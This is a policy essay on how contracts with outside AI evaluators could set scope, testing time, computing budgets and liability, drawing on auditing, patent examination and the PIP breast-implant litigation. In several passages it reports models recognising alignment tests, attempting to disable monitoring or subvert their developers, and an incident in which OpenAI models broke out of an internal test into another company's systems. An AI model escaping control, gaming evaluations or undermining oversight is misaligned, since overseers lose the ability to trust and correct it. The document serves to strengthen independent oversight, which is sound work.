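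### A reserved share for open-ended testing

The client can keep the list and set aside part of the evaluator's time for questions the evaluator chooses. These questions don't have to cover the entire company, because even on a narrow subject, a tester trying to defeat a system can try things its designers did not think of. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

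This approach works best when the evaluator already wants to search. A commercial firm with no such wish can spend the reserved days on minor variations of the required tests and truthfully report that it used the days. To discourage this, the contract can require a log of what the evaluator tried and why, including attempts that found nothing. A firm would be embarrassed to publish a log of trivial variations, though the requirement won't make it curious. The firm may also fall behind on the required tests and use the reserved days to finish them, which the contract can prevent by budgeting the two separately.

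### A duty to follow up warning signs

A contract can require the evaluator to do extra work if it sees something odd, and not otherwise. A European court has already held that some product certifiers have a similar conditional duty, which is easier to price than a general duty to be thorough.

Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the playbook, shows what following up can add. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so an evaluator interested only in the score could have recorded a pass. Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the version without the threat. The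 good result may still be right, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do when it did not suspect a test.

Because noticing a sign creates work, the duty gives an evaluator a reason not to notice it. The contract should therefore give examples of signs that count, such as a result that changes greatly with one scoring decision, and provide a separate allowance for the follow-up. Even then, the duty has no effect when the required results look clean, as they did when the Jetta was tested on rollers.

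### Claims to verify or refute

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposed building an evaluation around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Brundage and colleagues had already included verifying developers' safety and security claims in their definition of frontier AI auditing. Under such a scope, the developer has to make a factual claim, and the evaluator has to decide what evidence would settle whether it is true.

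Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
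3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI investigates the same four subjects. The third claim shows the advantage over a list most clearly. It concerns everything the model did inside the company, so an evaluator cannot check it by running an agreed set of tests. An evaluator that sees only selected records has to say that they cannot support a claim that broad.

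The second claim is weaker because it is partly about tests. It may be true if the developer's evaluations are strong and found nothing, even if the model would subvert its developer in a situation that no test covered. A stricter version would say that the model has no such tendency under the conditions in which the developer plans to use it. A developer that writes its own claims has an incentive to word them so that they are easy to defend. An evaluator who verifies a claim like "The model did not cheat on these 100 tasks" has done little more than run a protocol.

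Broad claims are hard to verify even with full access. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of a model's work and finds no attempt at subversion. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 record in 1,000 contains one, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the developer has a million records, nearly a thousand of them could still contain attempts. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would recognise any attempt it read. But one confirmed attempt is enough to refute a claim that the model never attempts subversion. A claim-based report therefore needs a third verdict for claims the evidence leaves unsettled, and honest evaluators will use it often.

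The third verdict also helps when a developer refuses access. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describes the dilemma. If an assessor makes its best guess despite the missing information, a developer with something unusually bad to hide is better off hiding it. If the assessor assumes the worst, its ratings stop being accurate estimates and the developer can more easily discredit them. An assessor that writes "Unsettled, because the developer would not show us the training records" avoids guessing in either direction, although this verdict harms the developer only if readers care.

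Buck also distinguishes producing new facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing facts that the developer supplies. Claim-based evaluation can easily become the second if the evaluator just reads a well-written safety case and checks whether the argument holds together. The Frontier Model Forum considers such reviews useful for finding unstated assumptions and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. It also warns that the documents may describe how systems should work rather than how they actually work, and that a review without hands-on testing is less likely to find new ways to defeat a safeguard. The terminals' designs might have looked convincing on paper. A scope based on claims should let the evaluator run its own tests, and should require at least some.

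Developers are also harder to compare if each makes different claims. A regulator or a group of evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing a common set of claims, as Apollo Research has begun to do for subversion. But Buck argues that comparability suits an assessor that wants to put pressure on companies better than one that wants to learn the overall level of risk, because developers are less willing to share private information when a frank answer may make them look worse than a rival.

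The three earlier cases suggest how far each kind of scope might have reached. The entries are judgements about what an honest evaluator would probably have done.

| Scope | Volkswagen diesels | Card terminals | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer fixed list | Finds the fault only if the author adds a road test | Finds it only if the author names the card connection | Could add age, disability and accuracy |
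| List and reserved share | Good chance, if the tester can take the car outside | Good chance, since the tester can attack the terminal as a whole | Could study who gets rejected, if the employer supplies the data |
| List and duty to follow up | Little chance, because the laboratory results look normal | Some chance, if the tester notices the exposed connection | A low ratio would start an inquiry, but a useless tool with good ratios would not |
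| Claim to verify | "The car meets the limit in normal driving" requires evidence from roads | "A criminal with simple tools cannot capture a PIN" requires an attack | "The software selects suitable people fairly" requires far more than ratios |

The claims look effective here partly because the right claim is easy to write in hindsight. Someone drafting a claim about diesel cars in 2008 might well have written "the car meets the limit on the standard cycle". A scope should therefore include both claims, which require the evaluator to consider whether the tests are adequate for a stated purpose, and a reserved share, which allows for purposes that nobody stated.

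### When the client draws the limits

Someone also has to decide which subjects lie outside the scope. OpenAI, as the client, did so for the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which had earlier prompted it to write a new test for straying models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to carry out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms.

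The parties agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out three subjects from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the models would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

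The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but not take it directly from the company's systems. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to another OpenAI model for their analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms, so readers could see most of the limits on their work.

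The boundaries stopped Wijk and colleagues from following leads. When one researcher suggested that something in the models' training might explain part of their behaviour, they recorded the suggestion and wrote that investigating it was out of scope. They also noticed related activity after 13 July but did not look into it. OpenAI's report covered events before and after the attack, Fortune reported, but the investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of the subjects that mattered most for preventing another incident.

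The narrow scope is defensible, because OpenAI was still investigating and an outside team with a few days could not have answered every question. METR itself thinks narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts more quickly, according to The Decoder. It says a thorough investigation would need much more, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI was also flexible. It had planned for two days on site, but invited the team back twice after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. Wijk and colleagues say the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

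That flexibility depended on OpenAI's goodwill. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence how an evaluator writes, even one that takes no fee and is strongly committed to publishing its findings.

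A contract can make exclusions visible and temporary, even when the client has good reasons for them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they ask for or explain a specific reason for refusing. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be open about the nature of their access and the broader terms of their work. If OpenAI had also been required to name a date by which someone independent would examine the excluded subjects, the quick investigation could have gone ahead without leaving them to OpenAI alone.

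### A sample scope clause

The following clause combines a fixed list of tests with claims, a reserved share and a duty to follow up. The parties would put the tests, claims, amounts of time and safety limits in schedules, because these will differ between evaluations.

> 1. The Evaluator will run the tests in Schedule A as written and report their results separately from its other findings.
>
> 2. For each claim in Schedule B, the Evaluator will choose its own methods, including tests of its own, and state whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. It may not find a claim supported if the Developer has withheld access that the Evaluator reasonably needed to reach that conclusion.
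>
> 3. The Evaluator will spend at least the time reserved in Schedule C on questions it chooses without the Developer's approval. Neither party may use this time to complete Schedule A. The Evaluator will keep a dated log of what it tried and why, including work that found nothing.
>
> 4. The Evaluator will investigate any sign it notices that a result may mislead readers, or that the model may pose a serious risk that Schedules A and B do not cover. Examples are a result that depends heavily on one scoring decision, evidence that the model recognised the test, and a credible concern from an employee. The Evaluator will continue until it can say whether the sign changes a conclusion or until it has used the follow-up allowance in Schedule C. It will report any sign it could not resolve.
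>
> 5. The Evaluator will test only the systems and networks listed in Schedule D and will stop when a condition in that schedule requires it. It may propose a test beyond those limits, but may not begin until the Developer and the owner of any other affected system have agreed in writing.
>
> 6. The Developer will answer each request for access within three working days and give reasons for any refusal. The Evaluator may publish a list of the refusals and of the subjects the Developer excluded, and explain how they affected its conclusions. For each excluded subject, the Developer will name a date by which an independent party will examine it, or state publicly that it has set none.
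>
> 7. Neither party will treat a finding under paragraph 3 or 4 as a failure of a threshold in Schedule A until someone has reproduced it by a method recorded in advance. The Evaluator may publish the finding sooner if it labels it unconfirmed and has given the Developer the time stated in Schedule C to fix any flaw that publication would help others exploit.

A developer's lawyers would probably object first to the duty to follow up, because it sounds unlimited. The allowance limits how much follow-up work the duty requires. Once the evaluator has used it up, it only has to tell readers about the unresolved sign, which takes a paragraph. In the imagined report that gave only METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator would have breached the clause, because it would have noticed how much the estimate depended on the treatment of the cheating runs and said nothing.

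Evaluators might object to the seventh paragraph, which delays any formal consequence of their best discoveries. Some flaws will also be hard to reproduce, particularly if a model behaves differently when its inputs resemble a test. But the developer can still fix a flaw at once, and the evaluator can still warn about it. Without such a rule, a developer would try to keep the reserved share as small as possible, because a false alarm could delay a release.

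Deciding who writes Schedule B needs as much care as drafting the clause itself. If the developer writes it alone, the claims will tend to be ones its existing tests can already support. A regulator could supply a common set of claims. Where there is no regulator, the evaluator could have the right to add one claim of its own, and a developer that declined to make it would have to do so publicly. If the developer would not state that its model has never tried to evade monitoring, for instance, readers could infer that it may know of a case or may not have looked.

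The clause would also have to override any confidentiality and approval terms like those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, or the evaluator could not publish the list of exclusions.

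## Setting the time and the testing budget

Reserving days for open-ended testing helps only if the required tests don't use them up. Evaluators who test only what the specification requires may want to look further but run out of time, in which case longer testing periods would help more than better incentives. Researchers have studied what auditors, inspectors and examiners skip when they have to hurry.

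### What people drop when they are short of time

A financial auditor works through a programme of steps and signs off each one. More than half of the auditors surveyed for the Cohen Commission, a 1970s inquiry into auditors' responsibilities set up by the American accounting profession, admitted that they had signed off a step without doing it. They most often blamed tight time budgets, but these motives are self-reported, and a tight budget is an easy thing to blame. Kelley and Margheim (1990), who also surveyed auditors, found such shortcuts most common when a time budget was tight but attainable, and less common when it was impossible to meet. Later surveys have not always found the same pattern.

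Signing off a step that nobody performed is false reporting, but an experiment by Braun (2000) examined behaviour closer to testing only what the specification requires. Practising auditors worked on a case in which their main task was to document the number and size of the errors in the accounts. Some of the errors also had features that suggested fraud. Auditors under greater time pressure concentrated on the main task and were less sensitive to the signs of fraud.

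*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed about 12,000 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in parts of Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, comparing inspections at different points in the same inspector's working day. Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced the violations cited by almost 4%. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer when the visit might keep them at work past their usual finishing time. Tiredness could explain the first effect, but the second seems more likely to come from wanting to go home.

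The best evidence on how the time allowed affects evaluation comes from patent examiners. An American examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions that would make it invalid. With each promotion, the patent office cuts the time it allows for a given kind of application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. After a promotion, examiners searched less, made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify, and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality. Promotion also changes an examiner's pay and seniority, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment, though it does account for examiners' growing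 experience.

The consequences were much worse at the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu. In December 2023 an independent committee reported 174 newly discovered irregularities in the company's safety tests and certification paperwork, affecting 64 models. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of relying on the car's sensors. The committee blamed extremely tight and rigid development schedules, which left no room for a failed test, and held management responsible for them. This is the committee's judgement about causes, not a measured effect. Daihatsu was also testing its own cars, so besides having too little time, its staff had commercial reasons to want a pass.

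The food inspectors and patent examiners were public employees, and the businesses and inventors could not dismiss them. They still became less thorough when rushed, so protecting evaluators from their clients will not be enough if the evaluators are always in a hurry. But lack of time and lack of motive are hard to separate. When time is short, an evaluator needs a stronger reason to make an extra check, because it means giving up something else, such as a required test or an evening at home.

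### How long AI evaluators get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. In the same month TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statement that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time with only simple harnesses, and that more elicitation would probably produce higher scores.

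Both reports are now old, and testing periods have not shrunk steadily since. Most entries below come from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so it is a weak source, although it quotes the developers' and evaluators' own documents. It also leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody published. The last two entries come from METR's reports.

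| Model | Date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release; length of access not stated |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
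| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The three weeks METR had with o3, which drew the complaint, were longer than it had with OpenAI's two earlier models in the table. In 2026, the published testing periods before a release have been two weeks or less. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

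Longer studies now take place outside the release schedule. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one risk-assessment exercise that ran from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. The OpenAI pilots whose length is public last between six weeks and four months. Evaluators therefore have more time in total than they did in 2025, but system cards still usually base their accounts of outside evaluation on a short test of a nearly finished model.

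### What the EU code expects

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation ...". AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. METR had half that time for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which shows that a developer can treat outside evaluators' time as more flexible than the code suggests. Anthropic may still have followed the code, because the wording allows exceptions and its own staff may have tested for longer.

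The code is vaguer about access. It calls for "appropriate" access to the model and to information about it, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests what each standard could mean in practice. Under best practice, evaluators would put questions to the model and read its answers, with only basic information about it. Under the state of the art, they would also see some of the model's internal signals and train it further on their own data, which may reveal abilities that are normally hidden. Under the more innovative standard, they would be able to examine and alter the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports.

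The paper suggests the first level for minor updates and the third for models whose abilities have jumped sharply. This is the researchers' interpretation, not an official one, so a developer could still argue that a week of questions and answers is appropriate. How much time is useful also depends on the evaluator's access. Three days is too short to do much with a model's internal signals, while an evaluator who has three months but only an ordinary chat interface may learn little more after the first few weeks.

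### Why short periods favour the fixed protocol

Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with one to three weeks can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. On that schedule, even an evaluator who wants to look further may do best to prepare a fixed protocol and run it as soon as access begins.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published before it took its present name, describes how the institute prepared for testing. Because deployment was often imminent, it designed its tests and drafted its reports, including the kinds of headline claims it expected to make, before it received the model. This protects quality under time pressure and makes it harder to choose a convenient method after seeing the results. It also means that the institute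 chose most of what to look for before seeing how the model behaved.

To avoid being bound by those choices, AISI planned three tiers of testing, with a surprising result at one tier leading to deeper work at the next. The first was automated and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The second added manual elicitation and new attacks, and took another one to two weeks. The third involved extensive testing by experts and sometimes studies of human users, and could take several weeks. If an evaluator has ten business days and finds something surprising at the first tier, it may have to write its report before finishing the second.

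Evaluators sometimes admit that they have run out of time. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time, according to miclchen's quotation from Anthropic's system card. Apollo received its first version of the model less than two weeks before the release. It had a motive to look further, since it knew which questions the existing tests left open. Its refusal was more useful to readers than a superficial report would have been. If AI evaluators behave like Kelley and Margheim's auditors, a testing period just long enough to finish the protocol is more dangerous than one that is clearly too short, because nobody has an obvious reason to object to it.

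Lack of time can also make an evaluator depend more on the developer's evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It complemented this with a small number of its own tests. METR may have preferred that balance even with more time, since a developer's internal data can reveal things that no outside test would. But an evaluator that relies on the developer's evidence is partly limited to the facts the developer chose to collect.

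Evaluators may need more hard tasks as well as more days with the model. METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities in June, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find it by testing alone. An evaluator has to build such tasks between evaluations, and a contract that covers only the testing period does not pay for that work. An entry in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that specialist evaluators could spread their research over several developers, but only if outside assessment becomes normal and does not depend on one cooperative company.

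Skilled people are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He thinks giving auditors a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing, because they mainly need access to people. Similarly, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material and so few days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments.

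This evidence suggests that time is often the tighter limit for nonprofit and government evaluators, which already want to find problems. It applies much less to commercial firms, because a firm that gains nothing from a discovery could use ten extra days to run the same protocol more slowly.

### How many runs a rare behaviour takes to find

The number of test runs matters most for behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 1,000 runs, on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in *n* runs is

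P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in an average of 1 in 1,000 runs, an evaluator has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs. With 3,000 runs, the chance is about 95%. An evaluator that wants a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour needs about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the probability that it occurs in a single run.

| How often the behaviour occurs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
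|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 runs | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 3% | 26% | 95% |

METR measures time horizons with six runs on each of 228 tasks, or about 1,370 runs in total. That is enough for its purpose, but gives only about a 75% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If customers ran the released model a million times a day, the same behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day.

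Computers can make thousands of runs at once, so the number of runs depends mainly on money and on the limits the developer sets. When someone has to read the results, people's time becomes the constraint. Suppose two testers need three days to get the model and its tools working, and can then review 120 runs a day between them. In five business days they can review 240 runs, which gives them a 21% chance of seeing the behaviour. In ten days they can review 840, for a 57% chance, and in 20 days 2,040, for an 87% chance. Doubling the period from five days to ten allows three and a half times as much testing, because the setup takes three days either way.

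The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who a model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. If attempts to disable monitoring fell to one in 5,000 runs whenever the model suspected a test, 3,000 runs would have only a 45% chance of revealing one. An evaluator might then learn more from making the test more realistic than from running it thousands more times.

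### How much computing each attempt gets

An evaluator also has to decide how long the model may work on each attempt. This is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result did not show the most the models could do.

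If a specification had named only the smaller budget, an evaluator could have complied fully and still understated the danger. The 59% is the largest improvement the institute found, and a larger budget may help less in fields where a model cannot easily check whether it has succeeded. Still, the finding shows why a specification should treat the token budget as an important choice. OpenAI recommends that reports state the budget and describe a score as a lower bound if more computing was still improving it.

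The right budget depends on which attacker the test is meant to imitate. OpenAI warns that too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe an attack is, and suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If one attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, a break-in costs $10,000 on average. That may be too much for a teenager but would be cheap for a criminal gang with a valuable target. An evaluator could therefore run most tests at an agreed budget and a few at ten times that budget, to see whether the conclusion changes.

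### Why testing the final version can come too late

A month of testing just before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks come from models that developers are already using internally. A misaligned model could run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before an outside evaluator receives the final version. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, so testing the model alone cannot reveal them. Apollo adds that models can recognise when they are being evaluated.

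Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into another company's systems. No test of a final version could have prevented it, because it happened much earlier in development. The argument is convincing for risks inside the developer but weaker for misuse by the public, such as getting help with making a weapon, where the model that matters is the one people can use.

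Starting earlier risks testing a model that changes before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a version supplied at the start of a 20-day evaluation may differ too much from the one the developer eventually deploys. METR (2026) completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using an early snapshot, and published them on 9 November. By then METR had finished its longer assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for a broader view based on much more internal information. The longer assessment had both more time and more access, so its greater depth does not show what more time alone would achieve.

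A sensible compromise is to do most of the testing on an early version of the model and repeat the most important tests on the final one. AISI considered a similar approach, with most testing on "proxy" models available earlier, but said that nobody had settled how similar a proxy needed to be to the final model.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment inside the developer, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that is not yet possible, they prefer periodic reviews of flexible length. Continuous access would largely solve the problem of evaluators arriving too late, and would let them check whether a fix still works months later.

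It could also make them less willing to criticise. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk at the company and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see its staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Keeping the same evaluator but rotating its staff would reduce this risk and keep some of what it had learned, though each newcomer would need time to catch up.

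### Contract terms that protect time

These terms could accompany the scope clause suggested earlier. The 20-day figure follows the EU code, and the other numbers are starting points for negotiation.

> (1) The Evaluator will have at least 20 business days of working access before the Developer releases the model. The parties may agree a shorter period for a minor update if they publish the reason. (2) The period begins on the first day the Evaluator can run the agreed version of the model with the agreed tools and computing budget. Each day on which any of these is unavailable extends the period by one day. If the Developer later changes the model in a way that could affect the results, the Evaluator will have at least five further business days to repeat the tests it considers most important. (3) The Developer will pay for a reserve of 15 staff days and the computing they require, which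 the Evaluator may use before or after release to follow up anything it noticed. The Evaluator will record how it used them. (4) The Evaluator's report will list, with reasons, each planned test that it shortened or did not run and each serious lead it did not pursue. For each main result, the report will give the number of runs and the token budget, and indicate whether a larger budget was still improving performance.

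The start date matters because a developer can announce a four-week evaluation and spend the first week fixing a broken connection. If the period starts only once access works, the developer bears that delay instead of the evaluator. A developer facing a competitor's launch will dislike this, and four weeks is a long time in a field that moves so quickly. Early access shortens the wait, because the 20 days can run while the developer is still finishing its own tests.

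Evaluators that decline fees, such as METR, could ask a donor or a pooled fund to pay for the reserve instead. For a commercial firm, payment removes the largest cost of an extra week, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm will use the week well. If the reserve can continue after release, the evaluator can keep following a lead past the launch date, and the developer doesn't have to delay the launch for every lead. A lead that suggests serious danger should still go straight to the people deciding on the release.

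The fourth term, a duty to list unfinished work, costs the least. It lets an evaluator skip a test and say so, whereas the auditors in the Cohen Commission's survey could hide a skipped step by signing for it. The list would fit with the openness the AI Evaluator Forum asks of evaluators and would give the next evaluator a place to start. Every evaluation is incomplete, and readers can judge a gap only if they know about it. This answers a worry developers may have, that the list will make a sound evaluation look incomplete. Any evaluator free to describe its own work can publish such a list now, even if the developer refuses the other three terms.

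## Deciding what the evaluator is liable for

An evaluator with enough time and a broad scope may still stop at the required tests if it loses nothing by missing a flaw. In the earlier worked example, a commercial firm had reason to search for an extra week only if L, its loss from a missed flaw, exceeded $3.5 million. Few small firms have a reputation worth that much, but a court could make up the difference by awarding damages. Whether the threat of damages encourages an evaluator to look further depends on what the law holds it responsible for. European courts have disagreed about this for more than a decade in a case about breast implants.

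### Eight announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. To sell them in the European Union, it needed the approval of a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to check products before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. The EU's medical devices directive required TÜV to audit that system, examine the design file for the implants and make periodic inspections. It also said a notified body "may" visit unannounced and order tests.

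The design file named a medical gel made by Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Its staff hid this silicone before each audit. They always knew when one was coming because TÜV, according to the German court record, announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

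PIP had no money to compensate the women, so they sued its insurer, their surgeons, the clinics and TÜV. One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification exists to get products onto the market, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

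Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court reasoned that notified bodies need some discretion because the law requires them to be expert and independent, but that their duties would be "a dead letter" if they could ignore such evidence. It also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

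Schmitt still lost in June 2017, when the German court found that she had not shown that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the problem before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, ask how TÜV could have known, other than from public sources, if it had no duty to arrive unannounced. They think announced visits alone are very unlikely to reveal a fraud of this kind. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts dismissed the last pending claim in 2023, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, and Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts had also rejected claims.

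### The gel that PIP did not buy

The women eventually did much better in France. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to about 1,600 women and ordered interim payments of roughly €3,000 each. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that reversal in 2018. Three appeal courts then reached different results within five months in 2021. The court in Versailles found for TÜV. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), now found against it. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 whose papers did not show they had the certified model. The court in Paris held TÜV liable only from September 2006.

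The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) explains what persuaded the judges in Aix. PIP bought none of the approved Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. It had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its records but had not invented purchases of Nusil gel to replace them. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards. The judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, and said such a visit would inevitably have uncovered the fraud. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have shown that something was wrong.

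TÜV replied that auditors work from samples and that finding the mismatch would have meant reconciling orders, stocks and output across many materials. It argued that such a complicated exercise made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion, and that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. The criminal courts had accepted that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud, but the Cour de cassation still upheld the finding of fault. It sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon, because the Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants certified from April 2001, which was before the fraud began.

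A second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), is harsher about the auditors. The auditors, from TÜV's French subsidiary, had repeatedly found significant departures from PIP's approved procedures for sterilisation and complaint handling. They played down these problems, recommended that the certificate continue and grew steadily closer to the client. The Paris court had held TÜV liable only from 2006, but the Cour de cassation found this contradictory because the missing gel purchases were already visible in 2004.

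French courts have continued to rule against TÜV. In January 2024 a court ordered it to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the facts called for, and the guide's 2026 edition still cites both. Each woman's award is modest, but the total could be large. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers, cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women in the larger case received that much, TÜV would owe about €223 million.

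### When it pays not to look

The German and French courts applied the same European rule to different evidence. On the German court's record, TÜV never inspected PIP's business documents. The French judges had interviews from the criminal investigation in which auditors acknowledged checking purchases. TÜV therefore lost in France partly because its auditors had opened the records that contained the warning, and it might have had a better defence if they had not.

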